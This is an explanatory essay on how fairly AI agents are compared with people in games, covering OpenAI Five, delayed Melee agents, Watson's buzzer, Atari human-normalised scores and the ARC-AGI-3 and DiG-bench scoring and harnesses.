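We can learn more about the program's weaknesses from its 42 losses. Only 29 teams ever beat it, including the one with the ten-game winning streak. Irpan reports that after the April match, OG's captain N0tail said his team would start "winning very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. OG never got the chance, but the public games make his prediction more believable. Longer practice could reveal flaws in the program's judgement that two games against fast opponents would not.

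### Five copies of one player

If teamwork was the program's main strength, a fair comparison also has to consider how the teammates coordinated. Fogged, who played in the August match, told PC Gamer that human teams often stop to wonder whether they are stronger than the enemy, while OpenAI Five attacked immediately.

OpenAI trained this behaviour with a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. Each hero earned points during training for things such as collecting gold, and its reward was (1 − τ) times its own points plus τ times the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn none. With τ = 0, that hero gets 10 and the rest get nothing, whereas with τ = 1, all five get 2. OpenAI raised τ to 1 during training, so the heroes learned to make sacrifices for one another. Human teams can learn to do the same, so it is fair for a program to be good at it.

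The way the heroes shared information is harder to match. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the heroes had no explicit communication channel. But all five ran copies of the same network and received nearly identical data, so they could reach the same conclusion at the same moment without communicating. At every step, the final version also compared a quarter of the processed input across the five copies and passed the largest values to all of them. Berner and colleagues note that very little of the input differed between heroes, and they didn't test whether this pooling helped.

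Human teammates have to notice an opportunity, say so and wait for the others to respond. OpenAI Five did not have to follow anything like the audible-sounds rule proposed for robot football. It clearly played this version of Dota better than OG in those two games, but some of that margin may have come from being five copies of one player.

### How a delay makes the game harder

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, varied the delay between an agent choosing an action and the game carrying it out. Each new action joined the back of a queue of length *d*, and at each step the game carried out the action at the front. With a queue of three, an agent that decides to jump now will jump three steps later, after the three actions already waiting.

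If an action takes effect *d* steps after the agent chooses it, the situation may have changed by then, so a sensible choice depends on the actions already in the queue as well as on what is happening now. If there are |*A*| possible actions, there are |*A*|^*d* possible queues, and the number of situations the agent has to distinguish grows by that factor. An Atari joystick and button allow 18 actions, so a delay of five steps multiplies the number of situations by 18⁵, or about 1.9 million.

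Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents on six Atari games with delays of zero to five steps, each lasting 67 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games and had mixed effects in *Ms. Pac-Man*. They then turned to *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast fighting game that professionals play one against one. Performance against the game's own computer player also fell sharply as the delay grew.

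A wrong guess in Melee has severe consequences. A character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or stunned, and the right action in one may be useless in another. Small errors in position matter too, because an attack that falls slightly short does nothing.

People manage with slow reactions because they anticipate. A tennis player starts a return by estimating where the ball will be. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability, using a second neural network that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. With a queue of three, the agent proceeds like this:

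1. It takes the current state and the oldest action in the queue, and predicts the next state.
2. It takes that predicted state and the next action in the queue, and predicts again.
3. It does the same with the last action, which gives an estimate of the game three steps ahead.
4. It chooses its new action for that estimated state.

During training, the researchers compared each prediction with what happened and adjusted the network accordingly. The agent treated the opponent as part of the environment when making predictions, so it did not separately model what the opponent was trying to do.

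Agents with prediction did slightly worse than agents without it when playing against the game's own computer player. That opponent is easy to exploit, and the extra prediction network slowed training. But when agents with a four-step delay played one another, the one that predicted all four steps did much better than those that predicted two or none.

### Melee against a professional

The researchers then arranged games between their agents and Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. Melee runs at 60 frames a second, and these agents chose an action every second frame. An agent that acts every *f* frames with a delay of *d* steps has an average reaction time of *df* + (*f* − 1)/2 frames. For these agents, that is 12.5 frames with a delay of six steps and 14.5 with a delay of seven.

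| Delay | Average reaction time | Steps predicted | Training | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 208 ms | 0 | 7 days | 0 wins, 6 losses |
| 6 steps | 208 ms | 6 | 3 days | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| 7 steps | 242 ms | 7 | 10 days | 2 wins, 5 losses |

Earlier agents by Firoiu and others, which reacted without delay, had beaten professionals. With nearly human reaction times, the agent without prediction lost every game, and the agents with prediction were competitive but lost more often than they won. This is the clearest evidence here that a program's wins can depend on its reaction speed.

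The evidence for prediction is weaker because there were only 14 games at a delay of six steps. If prediction made no difference, the predicting agent would still have taken all three wins about 15% of the time. The games between agents are better evidence that prediction helped, but they don't show how much it helps against people.

The agents also kept other advantages despite the delay. They received the state of the game as data and could take up to 1,800 actions a minute. Firoiu and colleagues note that even top StarCraft players rarely exceed 400. An agent that reacts 200 milliseconds late but can adjust its actions 30 times a second is still much more agile than a person.

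Their results also suggest that evaluators should not add a delay to a program that was trained without one. The program would have learned to act on the current state, and might fail because it had not practiced anticipating. OpenAI Five trained with its delay, which was a queue of one step in Firoiu's terms, so its games against OG did not have this problem.

### Watson and the Jeopardy! buzzer

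Reaction time was also disputed in a contest that seemed to be about knowledge. In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Watson won the two-game match with $77,147, while Jennings finished with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Jeopardy! contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, and it could press its button about 8 milliseconds later. The show's staff had asked IBM to make Watson press a physical button like the other players, but this barely slowed it.

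At its fastest, Watson could press the buzzer within 8 milliseconds of the light coming on, which is faster than anyone can react. Good players listen to the host's voice and try to press just as the light comes on, rather than waiting to see it. In principle, this lets a person beat Watson, which did not anticipate the signal. But pressing early locked a player out, so when Watson had an answer ready and was at its fastest, a person had to press within those 8 milliseconds to beat it.

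Watson's speed on the buzzer helped only when it had found an answer with high enough confidence. But often all three contestants can answer, and then whoever buzzes first wins the money. The prize totals therefore overstate Watson's advantage in knowledge, if it had one.

Each game ended with a clue that everyone answered in writing, without the buzzer. Jennings and Rutter got both right, while Watson missed one, answering "Toronto" in a category about US cities. Two clues are far too few to show who knew more. But if all three had answered every clue in writing, the show would have been a good test of knowledge, and nobody would have had to agree on a fair reaction time.

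### The proposed Grok match

Elon Musk's proposed match between Grok 5 and a professional League of Legends team would remove some of the advantages that OpenAI Five had. League of Legends is a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. Grok's reactions and clicks would be held to human limits, and it would see the game only through a camera, so it would have to look around the map as people do.

Musk's conditions don't cover whether five copies of Grok could share information. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, he also said that Grok 5 could play any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting, but he set no limit on the experimenting. OpenAI Five's roughly 45,000 years of play against itself could count as experimenting.

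T1, the reigning world champions, replied within days that they were ready, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered Musk with "Let's Discuss". Sheep Esports found that most people in the sport expected T1 to win. Musk had proposed a match in 2026, but by early December of that year there were no reports of it taking place.

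## What does a score given as a percentage of human performance mean?

In many older video games, one person plays alone for points, unlike in StarCraft II or Dota 2, where a match has a winner. To compare an AI agent with people on the older games, researchers usually convert its points into a percentage of a person's score. They developed this practice on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They run these games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment.

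In 2015 DeepMind reported that its deep Q-network (DQN), which learned each game from the screen and the score, had performed comparably to a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. Later researchers called their agents "superhuman" on much the same scale.

### How DeepMind built the scale

On this scale, random play counts as 0% and the tester's average as 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for the *human-normalised score*:

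100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Subtracting the random score is necessary because some games give points for almost any action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists commonly used random-play scores, including about 10,780 points for *Crazy Climber* and 1.7 for *Breakout*. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative percentage.

The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. DQN played 30 rounds with the same time limit. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, running at 60 frames a second with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DeepMind therefore matched the interface and playing time fairly well, but not the amount of practice. A score of 100% means that DQN did as well as one person who had practised the game for about two hours.

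An invented game shows how much the choice of person matters:

| Player | Points | Percentage of the tester | Percentage of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Tester | 1,100 | 100% | 10% |
| Agent | 2,100 | 200% | 20% |
| Record holder | 10,100 | 1,000% | 100% |

A score given as a percentage of human performance depends on which human is used for comparison. An agent that scores 2,000 points above random play gets 200% if the human is a tester who scores 1,000 points above random play, but 20% if the human is a record holder who scores 10,000 above it.

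In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the tester averaged about 30 points. Clearing one screen of bricks is worth 448 points, or about 1,550% on the tester's scale. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports a score of 1,327% for DQN, which is less than a player would get for clearing one screen.

Reference scores differ between papers. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts DQN at 1,707% in *Boxing*. With the 2026 list's scores of 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the tester, DQN would have needed about 205 points to reach that percentage. A match ends when one boxer reaches 100, so the two papers must have used different human scores.

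The score also depends on where the game starts. DQN scored 43% in *Alien* when it started near the beginning of the game, but 7% when it started from positions taken from a person's game. In *Asterix*, its score fell from 70% to slightly below that of random play.

### Averaging across games

Researchers usually summarise dozens of games in one number. If an agent scores 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 5,000% on five games, its mean is 1,044%, even though it scored below the tester in four of them. Such huge percentages are especially likely in games where the tester barely beat random play, because the formula divides by the difference between the tester's score and the random score.

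The size of the one huge score does not affect the median, which is 60% here. But an agent can have a high median and still fail completely at many games. One that scores 110% in 29 games and 0% in another 28 has a median of 110%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) adds that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle, and recommends reporting both numbers.

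The mean and median of an agent's scores across games can be far apart. The best agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) had a mean of 3,133% of human performance over 56 games and a median of 409%. The choice of summary statistic can also change which agent looks better. In the same comparison, IMPALA-Macro beat plain IMPALA on the mean (1,801% against 1,655%) but lost on the interquartile mean (269% against 317%), which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

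Another option is to count every score above 100% as 100% before averaging. An agent then averages 100% only if it at least matches the tester in every game. Very high scores in some games can no longer offset failures in others, but the agent gets no credit for beating the tester. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the mean, median and interquartile mean together with the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below the human score.

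### Testing agents against human records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with the best scores people had registered online, which they found for 58 games. On the scale that sets the tester's score at 100%, these records had a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then a leading agent that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

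They also wrote a standard set of rules, SABER, because papers differed in how long agents could play and what they were told. Under SABER:

- The agent plays until the game is over, with a 100-hour limit in practice. The game also stops if the agent scores nothing for five minutes.
- The agent chooses from all 18 joystick and button combinations, not a shorter list of those that work in that game.
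- Training rounds end when the whole game is over. Some earlier researchers had ended them whenever the agent lost a life, which helped it learn to avoid dying.
- The game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of its new one.

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under these rules. The percentages below are medians, with random play at 0% and the human record at 100%.

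| Time limit | Rainbow | Records Rainbow beat | Rainbow-IQN | Records Rainbow-IQN beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

In half the games, Rainbow, the better agent, covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the record. Its originally published scores, with a 30-minute limit and looser rules, gave a median of 4.20%. Changing the rules lowered the median to 2.61%, a drop nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow.

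Time limits matter because people took several hours to set many of the records. In easy games such as *Enduro*, an agent that never dies scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Fan still prefers a 30-minute limit, arguing that an agent should score quickly and that in games like *Kangaroo* it can go round in a circle forever. That limit is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, but it puts them at a disadvantage against human records that took hours.

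The record scale is also unfair to agents because it compares an agent's average over 100 rounds with the best result from many attempts by many people. An agent can therefore fall short of the record without being worse than a good player on an ordinary day. Neither scale includes that player, who would score somewhere between a tester with two hours' practice and a record holder.

Some of the agents' failures came from how researchers trained them. To make games with different scoring easier to learn, they counted each reward during training as at most one point. In *Bowling*, this made a strike worth no more than knocking over a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes. Because it was trained toward a different goal from the human player's, its low score is weak evidence about whether it could have learned to bowl well.

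### What sticky actions do

An Atari game in the original software always starts in the same state and responds in the same way to the same actions, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that stores the sequences it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally tries a random change.

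Their remedy was *sticky actions*. On every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen. A memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game, while an agent that watches the screen can adjust.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
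| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in the first two games, but with them it lost most of its score in all three. DQN's scores hardly changed. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but that Rainbow still scored higher.

Sticky actions also make an agent's timing less exact, but they are a poor substitute for human reaction time. If the chance of a repeat is *s*, a new action waits exactly *k* frames with probability (1 − *s*)*s*^*k*, and *s*/(1 − *s*) frames on average. With *s* = 0.25, the average wait is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. The chance of waiting at least 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, is 0.25¹², roughly one in 17 million.

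An agent can also cancel an action that hasn't yet taken effect. In *Q\*bert*, where the character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off, the agent will probably be safe if it releases the joystick before landing on an edge. With a true delay, the old command would still take effect. Testing whether an agent depends on fast reactions therefore requires a fixed delay, like the one Firoiu and colleagues imposed on their Melee agents.

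### Two hours of practice against 38 days

Researchers commonly train an Atari agent on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or 38 days of continuous play, over 460 times the tester's two hours. Agent57, a later DeepMind agent, used 100 billion frames. Fan converts this to 52.7 years of play and points out that nobody can have practised an Atari game for that long, because the console isn't that old.

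Training time matters a great deal for a claim about how quickly an agent learns, but not much for a claim about its results, since a trained agent keeps its skill however long it took to learn. Counting only the human's two hours of practice also underestimates their preparation, because a person who has never played a game still knows that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions in which things looked different but the layout and rules stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

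| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Objects hidden among identical decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All these kinds of visual cue removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. Many gave up before finishing, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was.

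The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The agent's performance didn't change significantly when they removed the meaning of objects, hid them among decoys or disguised the platforms. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things similarly.

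In one pair of their results, people finished the small game in about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. The agent thus needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people with normal pictures and about 600 times as many with unfamiliar ones. This roughly suggests that familiar pictures explain part of people's advantage in learning speed. People were far faster even without them, but they still knew that things fall and that arrow keys move a character.

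Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random earned almost four times as much reward as the human players.

### Where later agents stand

In 2020, Agent57 beat the human tester's scores in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented an agent that did the same with 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours of play.

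The records lasted longer. In 2021 Fan counted at least 35 that none of the leading agents had beaten, and argued that it was too early to call any of those agents superhuman. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported an agent, LBC, that beat 24 of the 57 records. The paper used Agent57's settings rather than SABER's, so this count isn't directly comparable with the four records that Rainbow-IQN beat.

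LBC's mean was 10,077% of the tester's score. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mean of 76.67% on the record scale, with each game capped at 200%, and adds that no agent had yet averaged 80%. Since LBC had beaten 24 records, it must have scored well below the record in many of the other 33 games.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) still follows the older usage and describes any score above the usual human reference as superhuman. By that definition, the agent in the invented example is superhuman even though its score is a fifth of the record.

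## Is counting actions a fair way to compare people and AI in unfamiliar games?

Atari percentages compare how well an agent and people play, whether the agent has practised for two hours or for years. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, compares how much play each needs before it can win. Its 135 small puzzle games come with no explanation of the goal or of how things in the game behave. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

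The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built the games and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the games, in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line and the player has to work out that they must cover all the yellow targets. Later levels add complications, such as a second mirror line that moves. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, which help people a lot in ordinary video games.

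### The people behind the human reference

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, though its later data release gives 458 participants. In each 90-minute session, people tried about nine games. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes on it and stopped them after 30. Participants had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. They received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved.

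About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize admitted it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person can. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The other 110 games are harder for both people and AI, so people's success rate on them is probably lower.

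Some people might have solved more games with different incentives. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, and a person who earns $5 per solution has a good reason to abandon a hard game and try the next one.

The reference for each level is the *upper-median* player. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and picks the middle person, or whichever of the middle two took more actions. People who got stuck earlier are excluded, so on late levels the agent is compared with the more successful players. The reference can also depend on very few people. Only two of 12 players finished the sixth and last level of sp80, so the one who took more actions sets the standard for a level that carries 29% of the game's score.

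Results from a second group of people suggest that ARC Prize's reference is fairly demanding. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports 144 successful plays of the public games by 64 people recruited online, who took about 950 actions per game, compared with about 685 in the reference. The comparison is rough because the mix of games may differ and these people had to describe their thoughts aloud.

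### How the score works

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the reference player completed a level in *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the level score is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and a level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text says that level scores stop at 115%.) Level one has a weight of 1, level two a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and the benchmark score is the average over games.

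Suppose that an agent plays a game with three levels:

| Level | Weight | Reference actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 6, so the agent scores 1.5/6, or 25%. Another rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 3/6, so an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by being very efficient on the others.

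ARC Prize changed the scoring in April 2026, a few weeks after launch. Originally, the reference was the second-best player on each level, and level scores were capped at 100%. The reference was so strict that luck mattered too much. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and it could rule out the shortest solution. Because of the cap, a player who fell short of the reference on one level could not reach 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

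An agent can now score 100% without matching the reference on every level, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means it matched or beat the reference on all of them. In a six-level game, an agent that scores 115% on each of the first five levels could take about 26% more actions than the reference on the last one and still score 100%. This was not possible under the old cap.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An agent that scored 60% would therefore be behind the reference player, whose score is 100%, but probably ahead of most people who took the test.

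### What counting actions achieves

The games wait for the player, so reaction time and clicking speed make no difference, and evaluators don't need the caps on action rates that caused so much trouble in StarCraft II. Precise mouse control doesn't help either.

An action is also the same unit for both sides, since each one changes the game and shows the player the result. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needed, much as psychologists count an animal's practice in trials. Counting completed levels would not measure this. In a trial contest that ARC Prize held in 2025, the two best programs mostly tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a solution. The winner completed 18 levels this way but scored only 12.58%.

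In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Action counts still rule out the possibility that Astra solved the games by blind trial and error, but they no longer separate people from the best models as ARC Prize had intended.

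### What it leaves out

The score doesn't measure what happens between actions. A model can reason at length, or work through a hundred imagined moves, before it presses a key. People can think before acting too, but in a 90-minute session that takes time they could spend on another game. ARC Prize paid them for solutions, not for using few actions, so pressing a key to see what it did was often sensible. Models don't know how they are scored either, but they are under no time pressure.

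Astra's results suggest that long deliberation before each move wasn't essential. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. In a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, its scores ranged only from 96.7% at "none" to 99.9% at "high". But the "none" run cost the most, so these scores don't show that Astra could manage with less computing overall. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, against roughly $13 for a person's attempt. A better test of how much extra thinking matters would pay people for each action they saved and give them as long as they liked.

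The score squares the ratio of the reference's actions to the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the reference gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize wanted to separate nearly human play from clearly worse play, and thought 50% was too generous for an agent that took twice as many actions. In a forum post, the pseudonymous user momom2 objected that squaring the ratio and giving hard levels extra weight make the score most informative only when an agent is already close to human performance.

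The launch results support this objection. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In a six-level game, completing only the first level earns 4.8% at the reference's pace and 0.19% with five times as many actions. An agent could therefore score about 0.2% by slowly finishing the first, easiest level of every game. A very different agent could get the same score by finishing that level quickly in one game out of 25 and completing no levels in the rest. Anyone interested in weak systems should also look at the number of levels completed.

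ARC Prize also sets a *total action budget*, which stops an agent once it has used five times the reference number of actions on a level. People had a time limit but no such budget. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished after that point would earn less than 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level two also misses every later level, including ones it might have played well. When Han and colleagues raised the limits on both actions and time for one model, its score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%, a modest but not negligible change.

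### Forgetting the plan after every move

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI looked into the low score and found that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that kept its reasoning.

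According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this benchmark. He thought the comparison might be unequal because companies would use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

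ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a uniform way to compare companies' models, and adds that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. Everyone who played in San Francisco could remember, at each key press, what they had been planning. A model without that memory has a handicap the people didn't have, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it learns.

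ARC Prize keeps harnesses built for these particular games off its official leaderboard, arguing that they measure the designers' intelligence along with the model's. A team at Duke University built one while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the score on bp35 stayed at 0%. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves.

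### Pictures, numbers and perfect memory

People see each game as a coloured picture, while the official harness gives the model the same grid as 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize argued that this format wasn't holding models back, since the Duke harness had succeeded with it on some games.

Han and colleagues tested this and several other differences by changing the harness one step at a time. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

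| Change to the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids of numbers | 13.33% |
| Pictures in place of numbers | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05% |
| An archive of every past frame, which the model can re-examine | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00% |

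The switch to pictures produced the largest single gain. Yet when Han and colleagues put the grids of numbers back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with pictures. The format may matter mainly when memory is short. A grid takes up roughly 4,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and a picture about 308. The official harness could hold at most about 42 grids in memory. Some of the gain from pictures may therefore come from keeping more of the game in memory, rather than from pictures being easier to interpret. Testing the official harness with number grids and 13 times the memory would help separate these two effects.

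The table also shows where the model's conditions become better than a person's. ARC Prize's testers saw pictures and remembered what they had been doing, but they had no scratch pad or archive of every frame. The row with a continuous conversation, at 65.82%, best matches their situation. That score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester and below the reference player's. The later rows suit a claim about what the whole system can do, since anyone who uses the model can also use the archive.

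### DiG-bench and games made of text

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the pictures for both people and AI. Its 70 games have hidden rules and goals, and the player sees only a short string of characters. In one, the player has to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

Researchers wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC Prize's semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five, and the human advantage in steps disappeared. Gemini took 29 steps per level on average, against 47 for people. The medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so a few very long human plays probably account for much of the gap in the averages.

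This is good evidence that the advantage depends on how the game is presented, but weaker evidence that vision was the cause. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, and Battleday and colleagues could not reproduce their logic exactly in a line of text. Their harness also preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves, which the official one did not, so they changed the model's memory along with the format. Text also suits a language model just as pictures suit people, who can see mirror symmetry at a glance in a picture but have to work it out in a string. Neither version is neutral, and a test that used both would show how much people and models each depend on the format that suits them.

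The people in the DiG-bench study had advantages of their own. Battleday and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts and puzzle communities, told them to take their time and encouraged them to use pen and paper. Some played a single game for more than an hour. They were probably better at puzzles and better equipped than ARC Prize's testers, yet they took about as many steps as Gemini.

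DiG-bench doesn't score steps. Many of its games have a "creative mode" where players can experiment without using up their allowance, because Battleday and colleagues want to see whether a player can set up an informative experiment that doesn't lead straight to the goal. ARC-AGI-3 counts such experiments the same way as wasted moves, so ten actions of careful testing lower a player's score as much as ten actions of wandering, unless the test saves actions later.

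Finding the rules seems to matter more than how many steps a player takes. On the DiG-bench levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, it won 69. Comparing steps on shared levels leaves out the games where Gemini never worked out what to do.

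More elaborate harnesses helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3 but made no difference on DiG-bench. Prime Agent, which is built on Claude Opus 5 and had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better on the hardest DiG-bench games than Opus 5 in the basic harness. The basic harness already kept the model's reasoning and, in nearly all runs, the full history of the game. Much of the benefit of custom harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from restoring information that the official harness discards.

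### Whom other benchmarks count as human

Recent game benchmarks compare AI with different kinds of players. Han and colleagues also tested their harness on 34 browser games from GameWorld, which uses novice players as its human reference, and on ten games from AI GameStore, which uses the median player. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human reference on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human reference | What an AI system shows by matching it |
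|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Upper-median action count among people who completed the level | It learns as economically as a typical successful beginner |
| DiG-bench | At least one person won each game at the first attempt | It can solve whatever the best of the invited players could |
| GameWorld | Novice players | It plays as well as a beginner |
| AI GameStore | Median player | It plays better than about half the people tested |

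The claim that humans beat all 70 games in DiG-bench sets a much higher standard than the other claims, because it counts a game as won if any one person won it. Most models had one run at each game, and the best single model, Opus 5, won 50. Counting the models' wins together in the same way gives them 57, which reduces the human lead from 20 games to 13.

GameWorld and AI GameStore also support a different kind of claim. Battleday and colleagues note that AI GameStore, which adapts about a hundred existing games, explains many of the rules to the player. Beating its median player is therefore better evidence of skill at playing than of the ability to work out an unfamiliar game without instructions.

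### The latest scores

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 *semi-private* games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. Anyone can study the public games and adjust a harness to them, so scores on those games are weaker evidence of how well a system learns something new.

By late July 2026, several teams had reached 99% or 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists a system called Tycho at 100%. Some of these scores come from more than one attempt, whereas the human testers played each game once. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

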